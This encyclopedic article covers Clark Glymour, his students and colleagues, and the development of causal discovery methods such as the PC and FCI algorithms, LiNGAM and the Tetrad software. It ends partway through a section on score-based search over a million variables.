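# Clark Glymour's influence on machine learning of causes: students and legacy

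## How did Glymour and his students get a computer to search for causes?

Clark Glymour, born in 1942, is an American philosopher of science and one of the founders of causal discovery, the attempt to infer from data which variables cause which, often without experiments. In the 1970s he worked on the confirmation of scientific theories and the global structure of space-time in general relativity. In the early 1980s, at the University of Pittsburgh, he and three graduate students, Kevin Kelly, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes, began to write programs that take a table of measurements and search for the causal structures that could have produced it. He continued the work at Carnegie Mellon University, where it led to the Tetrad software and the book *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993).

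Glymour got the idea from sociology. In *An Academic Biography* (2019), a memoir for Carnegie Mellon University, he describes reading papers by Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner while on leave from Princeton. Blalock and Costner had shown, for a few simple cases, that statistical patterns could distinguish between rival causal explanations. Glymour wondered whether an algorithm could find all the relevant patterns in any collection of data and determine which explanations would account for them. He moved to Pittsburgh in 1979, recruited the students, and bought a terminal to reach the university's mainframe.

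In *Computation and Causation*, Scheines recalls that in 1982 he brought a conjecture to Glymour's office two or three times a week. Glymour would answer with a complicated counterexample, and Scheines would dispute the arithmetic, because Glymour was a careless calculator. They would then work through the example several times and get a different answer each time. After one especially long session, Glymour proposed that Scheines write a program to do the calculations, and Scheines bought a book on Pascal. Kelly later coded the general case in LISP. By 1984 the group had an automatic procedure for correcting a researcher's causal model.

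The students were going to graduate, though, and Glymour knew that he could not continue the work alone. Carnegie Mellon's president wanted a chapter of the honor society Phi Beta Kappa, which admitted only universities with a philosophy department, so in 1984 the university approached Glymour about founding a department. He had a comfortable post at Pittsburgh and little interest in administration, but the offer gave him almost complete freedom to hire, and he could bring in his own students. Spirtes and Kelly joined him first, and Scheines later.

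### The vanishing tetrad difference

The quantity that Glymour and Scheines kept miscalculating goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who used it in 1904 to argue that a single general intelligence underlies performance on different mental tests. The name "tetrad" refers to the four measured variables it involves at a time.

Suppose that one hidden ability drives scores on four tests, and that the tests have nothing else in common. Let the tests' correlations with the ability, called loadings, be 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A researcher cannot observe the loadings, because nobody has measured the ability, but can observe the correlation between each pair of tests. Under this structure, that correlation equals the product of the two tests' loadings. Tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and tests 3 and 4 at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

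Now split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two correlations. There are three ways to do it:

| Pairs of tests | One hidden cause only | Tests 1 and 2 share something more |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168 | 0.66 × 0.30 = 0.198 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 | 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 | 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 |

Every product in the middle column is 0.168, so the difference between any two of them is zero. Each product multiplies all four loadings together once, so their equality depends only on the causal structure, not on the values of the loadings.

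In the right-hand column, a second hidden factor that affects only tests 1 and 2 has raised their correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. Two of the three equalities now fail. The one that still holds does not include the correlation between tests 1 and 2 or the one between tests 3 and 4. A program that checks tetrads can therefore detect that the one-cause model is wrong and roughly where. It cannot distinguish a second hidden factor from a direct effect of test 1 on test 2, because either would break the same two equalities.

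In 1982 the group lacked a general rule for working out from any diagram of causes which tetrad differences must vanish. They had one by 1987, when they published their first book, *Discovering Causal Structure*. But Scheines later said the theory was "still stuck in linear land", because it covered only linear models, in which each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise.

### Causal graphs and what they imply

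Around 1988 the group came across work on Bayesian networks by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, without loops, that stores a large set of probabilities compactly by using the independences among the variables. Pearl and his students had also found a rule, d-separation, for reading those independences off the diagram. Scheines and his colleagues saw that their linear models were a special kind of Bayesian network, and that d-separation was the general link between causal structure and data they had been looking for.

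What follows relies on a few definitions from Spirtes's *Introduction to Causal Inference* (2010). A *causal graph* is a diagram whose points are variables and whose arrows mean "is a direct cause of". A is a direct cause of B, relative to the variables in the graph, if changing A while holding all the others fixed can change the probabilities of B. Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other.

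Two assumptions connect the graph to the data. Under the *Markov assumption*, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. For example, if exposure to a virus causes symptoms only by causing infection, then once a doctor knows whether a patient is infected, knowing whether the patient was exposed does not help predict the symptoms. The assumption applies only when the graph includes every common cause of the variables in it.

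The *faithfulness assumption* is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. In Scheines's example of a cancellation, a higher tax rate raises revenue directly but also lowers it by depressing the economy. If the two effects were exactly equal, the tax rate and revenue would look unrelated. Faithfulness rules out such coincidences, and Scheines concedes that it is "by no means uncontroversial". But without something like it, a search program could never use a missing correlation as grounds for deleting an arrow.

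Even with both assumptions, independences do not always settle the direction of the arrows. Consider three graphs:

- X→Y→Z
- X←Y←Z
- X←Y→Z

In the graphs X→Y→Z, X←Y→Z and X←Y←Z, X and Z are dependent, and they become independent given Y. No amount of data on these variables could tell the three graphs apart, because each graph can generate exactly the same probabilities as the other two. Under the Markov assumption, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For X→Y→Z the product is P(x)P(y|x)P(z|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of the value y given x. By Bayes' rule, P(x)P(y|x) equals P(y)P(x|y), so the product equals P(y)P(x|y)P(z|y), which is the formula for X←Y→Z. The same step applied to Y and Z gives P(z)P(y|z)P(x|y), the formula for X←Y←Z. The three graphs form an *equivalence class*: a set of causal graphs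 that imply the same independences and so cannot be told apart by them.

By contrast, in the fourth arrangement, X→Y←Z, X and Z are independent but become *dependent* given Y. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated, but if a car will not start and its tank is full, the battery is much more likely to be flat. A variable with two arrows into it is called a collider, and observational data can reveal the direction of the arrows at colliders. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines state in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993) that two faithful graphs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not themselves joined.

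This is the technical answer to the slogan that correlation does not imply causation. The slogan is right for two variables, but Scheines complains that statisticians and social scientists generalized it to any number, when a larger set of variables can reveal more.

### The PC algorithm

A program could now, in principle, list every graph and keep those that fit the independences in the data, but there are too many graphs for this to be practical. Scheines counts 64 possible graphs on three variables and more than 4 × 10²¹ on nine.

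The group's first general method, the SGS algorithm of 1990 (for Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines), avoided the list. It went through the variables pair by pair and joined two of them only if they stayed dependent given every possible subset of the rest. The method is correct but too slow to be practical with many variables. With 37 variables, confirming each real connection takes 2³⁵ tests, about 34 billion. The larger tests are also useless on real samples because they divide the data among too many combinations. If each variable takes three values, a test that conditions on all 35 others divides the data among about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations.

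The PC algorithm, which Spirtes and Glymour published in 1991, fixes both faults. The name comes from their first names, and *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, a 2026 review, spells it out as the "Peter-Clark algorithm". If no arrow joins two variables, they are independent given the direct causes of one or the other, and direct causes are always neighbors in the graph. So the program can start with the tests that condition on the fewest variables, delete connections as it goes, and condition only on variables that are still neighbors of one of the two being tested.

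Take a case where the answer is known. Let A be rain, B a lawn sprinkler on a timer, C a wet pavement and D a slippery one. The true graph is A→C←B, C→D. The program receives only measurements of the four variables. (*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, which Glymour, Kun Zhang and Spirtes published in 2019, works through a graph of the same shape.)

1. **Join everything.** Four variables make six pairs, so the program starts with six undirected edges: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D.
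2. **Test each pair with nothing held fixed.** Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so A–B goes. Every other pair is dependent.
3. **Test each remaining pair given one neighbor.** Given that the pavement is wet, rain carries no further information about whether it is slippery, so A–D goes. B–D goes for the same reason. In both cases the program records that C was the variable that did the separating. Three edges remain: A–C, B–C and C–D.
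4. **Test given two neighbors.** Nothing more separates, and no larger sets of neighbors are left to try.
5. **Find the colliders.** A and B both touch C but not each other, and the program separated them *without* holding C fixed. If C were a link in a chain between them, or their common cause, that would have been impossible. So both arrows point into C: A→C←B.
6. **Orient what follows.** The edge C–D is still open. If it ran D→C, then A and D would collide at C, and holding C fixed would have made them dependent. In step 3 it made them independent. So the arrow runs C→D.

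All three arrows are right, even though no one touched the sprinkler. If the researcher had left the sprinkler (B) out, the program would have found only that C separates A from D, and it would have returned A–C–D with no arrowheads. The program needs a second, independent cause of the wet pavement to determine the direction between wetness and slipperiness.

PC returns a single graph here by luck. In general, it returns an equivalence class of graphs, drawn as one diagram in which only some edges have arrowheads. An arrowhead means that the graphs in the class agree on the edge's direction. An edge without one may point in different directions in different graphs, but the 1993 version of the algorithm did not always find every direction that the independences imply.

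The method saves many tests when each variable has few neighbors. For 37 variables with at most four neighbors each, the book's worst-case formula gives about 89 million tests for the entire graph, but the authors found that typical cases need far fewer. They reported recovering sparse graphs of up to a hundred variables.

The guarantee holds only if there are no hidden common causes, meaning that every variable that affects two or more of the measured variables is itself measured. It also requires that every individual in the population have the same causal relations, that the graph have no loops, that the probabilities be faithful to the graph, and that the independence tests give correct answers. Spirtes and colleagues call this "a strong set of assumptions that is often not met in practice", but add that it is no stronger than what social and medical scientists already needed to justify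 the causal models they were publishing.

The condition on tests is especially important because one error can lead to others. Suppose that in step 2 a chance correlation in the sample leads the program to keep the edge A–B. A and B are now neighbors, so step 5 no longer finds a collider, step 6 has nothing to work from, and the program misses all three arrowheads because of one wrong test. Glymour and his coauthors knew this, and reported that in practice the program found edges much more reliably than directions. The same book gives a different algorithm for hidden common causes.

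The book was almost not published. According to Glymour, the statistician Stephen Fienberg pressed an editor at Springer to publish it, but a French reviewer then sent in a revised report claiming that PC could not possibly work. The reviewer had missed the second of the algorithm's two stages, which was on the next page of the manuscript.

### Interventions

A causal graph is worth the effort because researchers can use it to predict what will happen if someone acts. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Researchers represent this by erasing every arrow into that variable and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

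Scheines illustrates the idea with smoking, which causes both tar-stained fingers and lung cancer. Suppose that 30 percent of people smoke, that 10 percent of smokers and 1 percent of others get lung cancer, and that 80 percent of smokers and 5 percent of others have stained fingers. Then 8.9 percent of people with stained fingers get lung cancer, compared with 1.7 percent of people with clean ones. Stained fingers are therefore excellent evidence for an insurer who wants to predict claims. But giving everyone soap to wash off the stains would not lower the national cancer rate from 3.7 percent to 1.7, because the stains don't cause cancer.

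The graph shows why washing off the stains would not lower the cancer rate. Scrubbing everyone's fingers erases the arrow from smoking to stains, but the arrow from smoking to cancer remains and as many people smoke as before, so the rate stays at 3.7 percent. Before the intervention, the joint probability is P(smoking) × P(stains | smoking) × P(cancer | smoking). The intervention replaces the middle factor with the new probability of stains after washing and leaves the other two unchanged. The 1993 book generalizes this as the Manipulation Theorem. With it, a researcher who knows the graph can calculate the effect of an action from data on a population in which nobody has yet taken it.

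### The question of credit

In an interview with the philosopher Richard Marshall, Glymour says that he, Spirtes and Scheines created the causal interpretation of Bayesian networks and the first correct search algorithms for them. He adds that Pearl "thrice denied" that such graphs have a causal interpretation, and seems to have changed his mind only after learning of Spirtes's discoveries. He also calls Pearl's other work wonderful and crucial. According to Glymour's Carnegie Mellon page, *Clark Glymour*, the causal interpretation was in place "by 1990".

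Pearl's recollections support part of this. In *Causal Inference* (2022), an interview with the epidemiologist Ian Shrier, he says that in the 1980s he and his colleagues thought about causation but did not dare to write down causal assumptions, and believed they were doing statistics. He adds that they always drew their networks with causes as parents and effects as children, so the networks were causal diagrams even though they did not call them that.

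Pearl and Scheines give nearly the same history of interventions. Pearl traces the idea to the economists Trygve Haavelmo, in 1943, and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who in 1960 simulated price fixing by deleting equations from a model. He credits Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines with turning that operation into the removal of arrows from a graph, and dates the step to 1991. Scheines dates it to 1989 and also names Haavelmo as a forerunner. Pearl's best-known tools for calculating the effects of interventions, the back-door criterion and the do-calculus, followed in 1993 and 1994.

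Glymour's claim about search algorithms needs more qualification. As early as 1987, Pearl and George Rebane had published a method for recovering "causal poly-trees" from statistical data. It covers only graphs in which at most one route joins any two variables, but the word "causal" in its title is hard to reconcile with the story of the three denials. The SGS algorithm, which handles loop-free graphs of any shape, appeared in 1990. In the same year, Pearl, Dan Geiger and Thomas Verma stated a result that entails the theorem behind SGS, and Verma and Pearl proposed a search procedure that Spirtes and colleagues treat as a variation on it. On that evidence, the Carnegie Mellon group was first with a general algorithm, by a narrow margin and with tools that came largely from Los Angeles. In the acknowledgments of their 1993 book, the group gave Pearl more credit than Glymour did in his interview,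 writing that Pearl had shown them how to connect conditional independence with causal structure and that this connection "proved essential".

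## What did his students and colleagues add?

The PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden common causes, often leaves arrows without a direction, and doesn't use experiments. Much of the Carnegie Mellon group's work after 1991 aimed to remove these limits. Glymour estimates in his Carnegie Mellon University memoir that his former doctoral students once made up about two-thirds of the philosophy faculty, but several of the best-known extensions came from colleagues or other people's students.

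| Person | Tie to Glymour | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Kelly | Doctoral student, Pittsburgh | Formal learning theory |
| Richard Scheines | Doctoral student, Pittsburgh | Measurement models, education |
| Peter Spirtes | Pittsburgh graduate student, later colleague | PC, hidden common causes |
| Joseph Ramsey | Doctoral student, San Diego | Tetrad software |
| David Danks | Doctoral student, San Diego | Changing causes, psychology, AI ethics |
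| Mara Harrell | Doctoral student, San Diego | Philosophy teaching |
| Joel Smith | Doctoral student | University computing, teaching |
| Christopher Meek | Carnegie Mellon graduate student | Hidden common causes, search by scoring |
| Thomas Richardson | Carnegie Mellon graduate student | Hidden common causes, feedback |
| Jiji Zhang | Carnegie Mellon student who worked with Spirtes | Hidden common causes, faithfulness |
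| Robert Tillman | Carnegie Mellon student who worked with Spirtes | Nonlinear models |
| Frederick Eberhardt | Carnegie Mellon doctoral student | Choice of experiments |
| Kun Zhang | Colleague from machine learning | Nonlinear models, shifting data |
| Biwei Huang | Carnegie Mellon doctoral student | Shifting data |

Glymour remembers recruiting Spirtes as a graduate student, but according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Philosophy’s Tetrad Project Awarded International AI Honor* (2020), Spirtes already had his doctorate and was taking a master's degree in computer science when he joined.

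### Hidden common causes

Suppose hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and drownings. A discount also raises sales, and a lifeguard strike also raises drownings. The true graph is discount → sales ← weather → drownings ← strike, and the program has data on every variable except the weather.

Here PC correctly keeps the edges discount–sales, sales–drownings and drownings–strike, but its rules give the middle edge contradictory directions. Discounts and drownings are independent when sales are not held fixed, so sales must be a collider, and the middle edge must point from drownings to sales. But the strike and sales are independent when drownings are not held fixed, so the same edge must also point from sales to drownings.

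The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines described in their 1993 book, allows for this. It puts a separate mark at each end of an edge. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable is not a cause of the one at the other end. A plain tail means that it is a cause, perhaps an indirect one. A small circle means that the independences do not settle the matter. For the beach data the output is:

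discount o→ sales ↔ drownings ←o strike

Sales and drownings do not cause each other, but they stay dependent whichever other variables the program holds fixed, so they must share a hidden common cause. The circle next to "discount" means that discounts may raise sales, something unmeasured may affect both, or both may be true. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, which works through a graph of this shape, adds that no algorithm using only conditional independence could tell these three possibilities apart.

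FCI can also rule out a hidden common cause. In the earlier wet pavement example, rain and slipperiness were independent given wetness. If something unmeasured had affected both wetness and slipperiness, wetness would have been a collider between rain and that unmeasured cause, and holding wetness fixed would have made rain and slipperiness dependent.

When hidden variables are allowed, infinitely many graphs can fit the same independences, so FCI outputs only the features they share. Richardson and Spirtes developed a general theory of such summaries in "Ancestral Graph Markov Models" (2002), and Jiji Zhang later proved that an enlarged set of FCI's rules is complete, meaning that it finds every arrowhead and tail that the independences determine. "Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias" (2026) still builds on both results.

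A related problem is selection bias. If a hospital admits people who have either of two unrelated diseases, the diseases will be correlated among its patients. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, first published in 1995, showed that FCI still works on such samples if researchers interpret the marks in its output more weakly. The output usually contains less information, but it can still establish that one variable causes another, or does not. They had to assume that the sample and the population have the same causal graph. That assumption would fail if a drug affected only women and the study included only men.

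In *Automated Search for Causal Relations*, Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues ran the PC and FCI algorithms on a survey of 10,318 Wisconsin high-school seniors. FCI's output indicated that parental encouragement causes plans to attend college, and that the two have no hidden common cause. From this output, they calculated that about 57 percent of students would plan on college if all parents gave high encouragement, and 6 percent if all gave low encouragement. With PC, the figures were 48 and 10 percent. Nobody has tested these predictions in an experiment, so the comparison shows only that dropping PC's strongest assumption changed the estimates modestly in this case.

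FCI is also slow. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011), which Richardson co-wrote, calls it infeasible for large graphs and proposes RFCI, a much faster variant whose output can be less informative.

### Arrows that independence tests leave open

With only two variables, PC cannot find the direction of causation. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu, Patrik Hoyer, Aapo Hyvärinen and Antti Kerminen, researchers outside the Carnegie Mellon group, showed that the noise can reveal it. Their method is called LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model.

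A toy example shows why it works. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the noise E also be 1 or −1, independently of X, and let Y = X + E. There are four equally likely cases:

| X | E | Y | Error when predicting Y from X | Error when predicting X from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The best straight-line prediction of Y is X, and its error is the noise, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever X is. The best straight-line prediction of X is Y/2, and its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. This second error is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it. A program that fits both directions and checks whether the error is independent of the predictor will therefore choose X→Y.

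The check fails when both the cause and the noise follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, because then the error is independent of the predictor in both directions. If the relation is linear, the check works for any other combination of distributions. For many variables, LiNGAM represents the system as **X** = **BX** + **E**, where the matrix **B** holds the strengths of the direct effects, and this rearranges to **E** = (**I** − **B**)**X**. Independent component analysis, a standard technique for separating mixed signals, estimates the matrix that turns the data into independent noises, and the program reorders and rescales that matrix to obtain **B**.

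LiNGAM returns a single graph instead of an equivalence class, even when effects cancel exactly, so it does not need the faithfulness assumption. But it requires linear relations, at most one Gaussian noise term and no hidden common causes. Glymour, Kun Zhang and Spirtes argue in their review that exactly Gaussian noise should be rare, because a sum of independent influences is exactly Gaussian only if every influence is. But sums of many influences come close to Gaussian, and the closer they come, the more data the method needs. They leave open how often this makes the method unreliable in practice.

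Nonlinear relations can also break the symmetry, even with Gaussian noise. Hoyer, Dominik Janzing and three co-authors showed this for models in which the effect is a curved function of the cause plus noise. Kun Zhang went further. He worked in machine learning, and Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, list the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany beside Carnegie Mellon as their affiliations. With Hyvärinen he studied the *post-nonlinear* model:

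Y = f₂(f₁(X) + E)

Here f₁ is the effect of the cause, E is the noise, and f₂ is a further distortion, such as that of a measuring instrument. The linear model and Hoyer's model are special cases. Noise that multiplies the cause is another, provided all the quantities are positive, because X × E equals exp(log X + log E). Zhang and Hyvärinen proved that, under mild conditions, the causal direction is identifiable except in five situations, including the linear Gaussian case.

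Some restriction on the functions is necessary, because if the effect could be any function of the cause and the noise, a program could always find independent noise in both directions. The inferred direction therefore depends on both the data and an assumption about the form of the relation, and it may be wrong if that assumption is badly wrong.

The gain can still be large. Tillman, Arthur Gretton and Spirtes combined PC with tests for nonlinear relations to make an algorithm called kPC, and *Automated Search for Causal Relations* describes its results on data from 398 cars. In the ordinary PC output, fuel economy causes a car's weight and horsepower, while in the kPC output, weight and horsepower cause fuel economy. kPC relies on one more assumption, which rules out cases where a model with noise added to the effect fits the data only in the wrong causal direction. It is an open question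 whether this assumption is as well justified as faithfulness.

Kun Zhang also worked on data whose distribution shifts, which PC treats as a defect. In 2020 Huang, Zhang, Glymour and four co-authors published CD-NOD, a method that adds the time or place of each measurement to the data as an extra variable. Suppose that one region gets more rain than another, but rivers in both respond the same way to a given amount of rain. Then river level is independent of region once rainfall is known. Rainfall cannot have changed which region a measurement came from, so the first arrow is region→rainfall. Holding rainfall fixed made region and river level independent, so rainfall is not a collider and the second arrow is rainfall→river level. Independence tests on data from one region could not have oriented that edge.

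### How many experiments are enough?

A researcher who can intervene need not rely on assumptions about noise, but may need many experiments. Finding all the causal relations among N variables can take N − 1 experiments if each randomizes only one variable. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, first published in 2005, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines showed that at most log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are needed if each can randomize any number of variables at once, independently of one another.

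They consider what an experiment shows about each pair of variables, A and B. Suppose it randomizes A but not B. If the two remain dependent whatever else is held fixed, A is a direct cause of B. If they don't, either B causes A or the two have no direct connection, because randomizing A removes the influence of other variables on it. An experiment that randomizes neither shows whether they are connected but may not show the direction, and one that randomizes both shows nothing about the pair. So it is enough that, for each pair, at least one experiment randomizes exactly one member and at least one randomizes neither.

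A researcher with eight variables can number them from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomizes the four variables whose first digit is 1, and two more experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomizes one variable but not the other, which tests the direction of causation between them. In a fourth round, the researcher only observes, to determine which pairs are connected. This takes four experiments instead of seven, and for 1,000 variables it takes 10 instead of 999.

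If the researcher can randomize only a few variables at a time, the reduction in experiments is smaller. With 64 variables and at most eight randomized at once, the formula gives 19 experiments, compared with 63 when variables are randomized one at a time and 7 when there is no limit.

The theorem assumes no hidden common causes, no selection bias and no feedback. It also assumes each experiment reveals the independences without sampling error, so it gives the number of experiments but not the number of subjects each would need. Eberhardt and colleagues had genetics in mind, where researchers can suppress several genes at once, but they acknowledged that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomizing its activity. Eberhardt later worked with Hoyer and Scheines on linear systems with feedback, and with Hoyer on hidden variables.

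### Measurement, software and ethics

Scheines kept working on causes that nobody can measure directly. In a questionnaire, every answer may depend on the same few hidden traits. All the answers are then correlated, and FCI can only join every pair with an edge and leave every edge mark undetermined. The BuildPureClusters algorithm, by Ricardo Silva, Scheines, Glymour and Spirtes, uses tetrads again. Four questions that measure one trait satisfy all three tetrad equalities, while two questions on one trait and two on another satisfy only one. The program uses such patterns to sort questions into clusters and discards any question that measures more than one trait or directly affects the answer to another.

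Factor analysis, the usual technique, indicated two hidden traits in a survey of test anxiety among 335 Canadian students, but a model built from its output clearly failed a statistical test. The BuildPureClusters program found three traits, and the resulting model passed. The program had already dropped the questions that did not fit, so passing is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem.

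Scheines also applied causal search to education. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Theory of Causation*, he and Martina Rau analyzed the log files of a fractions tutor and found evidence that children learn more if they understand fractions before drilling the arithmetic. The university's online course on causal reasoning provided a rough test of FCI. From the 2002 data, FCI inferred that printing out the text kept students from doing the interactive exercises, and that doing the exercises raised final grades. In 2003 the instructors warned students about this. Fewer students printed the text, more did the exercises, and FCI's graph of the new data matched what Spirtes and colleagues expected after such an intervention. They do not report whether grades rose.

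Ramsey turned the methods into software that other scientists could use. He joined the team as a systems developer in the late 1990s, built the Java version of Tetrad with help from the others, and made many of its algorithms much faster. The program offers dozens of search methods and can simulate data from a known graph, so users can check a method before trusting it.

Danks took his doctorate at San Diego in 2001 and became professor of philosophy and psychology at Carnegie Mellon. Glymour's work already had a link to psychology. He told Marshall that he and the psychologist Alison Gopnik had looked for a mathematical framework for how children learn about causes. Danks also studied causal relationships that change without warning, as when a brake line breaks. He and Erich Kummerfeld, a doctoral student, proved that no statistical method can both converge to the truth in a stable world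 and guarantee some chance of noticing a change within a known time. He later moved toward the ethics of AI. CNAS's *Dr. David Danks* lists him as a former chief ethicist of Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society. In January 2026 he took up a chair in philosophy, AI and data science at the University of Virginia, as the Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025) had announced. He still works on causation, and in *Causal Graphical Models and Their Applications*, Sucar and Danks (2026) introduced a collection of new research on it.

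### Kelly and the number of times a method changes its mind

Kelly wrote some of the first Tetrad code, but he turned to the more general question of what anyone can reasonably demand of a method that learns from data. His answer comes from formal learning theory, which studies methods by what they would do in every situation that might be real. The basic demand is that the method converge, meaning that it eventually settles on the truth whichever situation is real. It need not indicate when it has done so. Glymour co-wrote a 1989 paper with Kelly, *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, on when inquiry can meet such a standard.

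Convergence alone is a weak requirement, because a method can give absurd answers for a thousand years and still converge. In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (2001) adds the aims of converging quickly and avoiding retractions, which occur when a method withdraws an answer it has given.

Kelly used retractions to defend Ockham's razor, the preference for simple theories. Suppose a scientist wants to know how many distinct effects a system has. Small effects take longer to detect, and two have appeared so far. A scientist who answers "two" will change her mind only if a third appears, but one who answers "three" in advance may have to change his twice. If no third effect appears for long enough, he must switch to "two", because otherwise he would never reach the truth if there were only two. If the third then appears, he must return to "three". The simple answer therefore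 leads to fewer reversals in the worst case, whether or not it is more probable. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), Kelly argues that the standard justifications of the razor are wishful, circular or irrelevant.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson applied the same reasoning to causal discovery in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, first published in 2010. They proved that for linear Gaussian and discrete models, any definite causal conclusion that a convergent method draws from observational data may be reversed any finite number of times as the sample grows. A dependence between two variables may be too weak to detect in a thousand cases but obvious in a million. Until the program detects the dependence, it treats the variables as independent and orients arrows accordingly. Detecting it can reverse an arrow, and detecting a still weaker dependence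 can then reverse the arrow again. In simulations with the group's own software, they repeatedly got the same arrow to flip twice.

This makes the convergence proofs for PC and FCI less useful to someone with a fixed amount of data. They show that the methods eventually reach the right answer, but not how likely an error is at the current sample size. Spirtes and Jiji Zhang obtained firmer guarantees by strengthening the faithfulness assumption. Kelly accepts the reversals and holds that a method is justified if no other method could do better. The group's practice of relying on statistical tests does well by that standard, because it retracts conclusions no more than necessary. The theorem does not cover LiNGAM, which needs non-Gaussian noise.

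Kelly's students have continued the approach. Hanti Lin completed his doctorate under Kelly in 2013, and his *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) traces the tradition from the philosopher C. S. Peirce to statistics and machine learning. Konstantin Genin, who finished in 2018, went on to lead a research group on the epistemology and ethics of machine learning, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ph.D. Alumni*.

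### The group today

Most machine learning researchers work in Python, while Tetrad is written in Java. Python programs could call Tetrad, but users had to install Java and could not easily modify the algorithms. In November 2021 the group released causal-learn, a free Python library that *A Guide to Bayesian Networks Software Packages for Structure and Parameter Learning* (2025) describes as a translation and extension of Tetrad. In *Causal-learn* (2023), Zheng, Huang and colleagues list PC, FCI, CD-NOD, LiNGAM and the post-nonlinear model among its methods, along with one for finding causal relations among hidden variables. Running PC takes one line of code. The paper's nine authors include Spirtes, Ramsey, Kun Zhang and Shimizu, and work at universities in the United States, China, Japan, Australia and the United Arab Emirates.

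The group now calls itself the CMU CLeaR-Aether Group, with CLeaR short for "Causal Learning and Reasoning". Its leaders are Kun Zhang, Spirtes, Ramsey, Huang and Glymour, who retired from the department in 2019. Huang is at Aether AI, a company that funds part of the research. In June 2026 the group opened an online version of causal-learn. It describes this version as an "agentic platform for causal discovery", meaning an AI system carries out steps of the analysis for the user.

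## How well do the programs find real causes?

Researchers who simulate data know the true causal graph, so they can count a program's mistakes. With real data, they usually need an experiment to check whether an arrow in the graph is right. The largest attempt to use the Carnegie Mellon methods on real problems began in 2014, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $11 million over four years to a new Center for Causal Discovery in Pittsburgh.

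### The Center for Causal Discovery

Gregory Cooper, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Pittsburgh, directed the center. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Philosophy Department Partners With Pitt To Maximize Data Science* (2014) lists the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, Yale and Rutgers among its partners. Glymour was a principal investigator alongside Cooper, and he and Nicholas Nystrom of the supercomputing center led the work on algorithms. Glymour said that the idea of computerized aids for causal inference had been controversial, and that "with this award, it should be less so".

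The Center for Causal Discovery chose three test problems, which it describes on its website. The cancer team looked for the genetic changes that drive a tumor and the cell signals they disturb. The lung team studied why some people develop chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or pulmonary fibrosis, and why they get worse. The team first had to separate the signals of different cell types, because most tissue samples mix them. The brain team wanted to map the influences among thousands of small brain regions and to compare people with and without autism.

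Cooper said in Pitt Chronicle's *Q&A with Director of Center for Causal Discovery, Gregory Cooper* that more than 50 scientists were working for the center after a year. The NIH record of the grant, which ended in August 2018, lists 61 publications, but not all of them are about causal search. One is about a gene that marine mammals lost long ago. The center also released free software and trained biomedical researchers to use it.

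Its clearest success came from the cancer project. An algorithm predicted interactions among four proteins that researchers had not previously studied together, and biochemical experiments confirmed this causal prediction. According to NIH's *BD2K Wow Stories* (2017), disrupting the group of proteins also blocked abnormal signals from mutated TP53, a gene with mutations in about half of human cancers. But the team had written the algorithm specifically for cell signaling, so the result does not test PC or FCI. The Center for Causal Discovery's publication list includes Cooper as an author of the 2016 paper, but not Glymour, Spirtes, Scheines or Ramsey.

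The lung team had fewer results. In 2017 it was still generating hypotheses about how disease progresses, and it planned to test them in experiments.

### A million variables

The Carnegie Mellon group's main contribution was speed. PC decides which edges to keep by testing independences. The center's best-known program compares graphs by a score instead, which goes up when a graph fits the data better and down when it has more arrows. A common version is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

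score = 2L − ck ln n

Here L is the log probability of the data under the fitted graph, k is the number of quantities the program estimated, n is the sample size, and c is a multiplier that the user can raise to get fewer edges.

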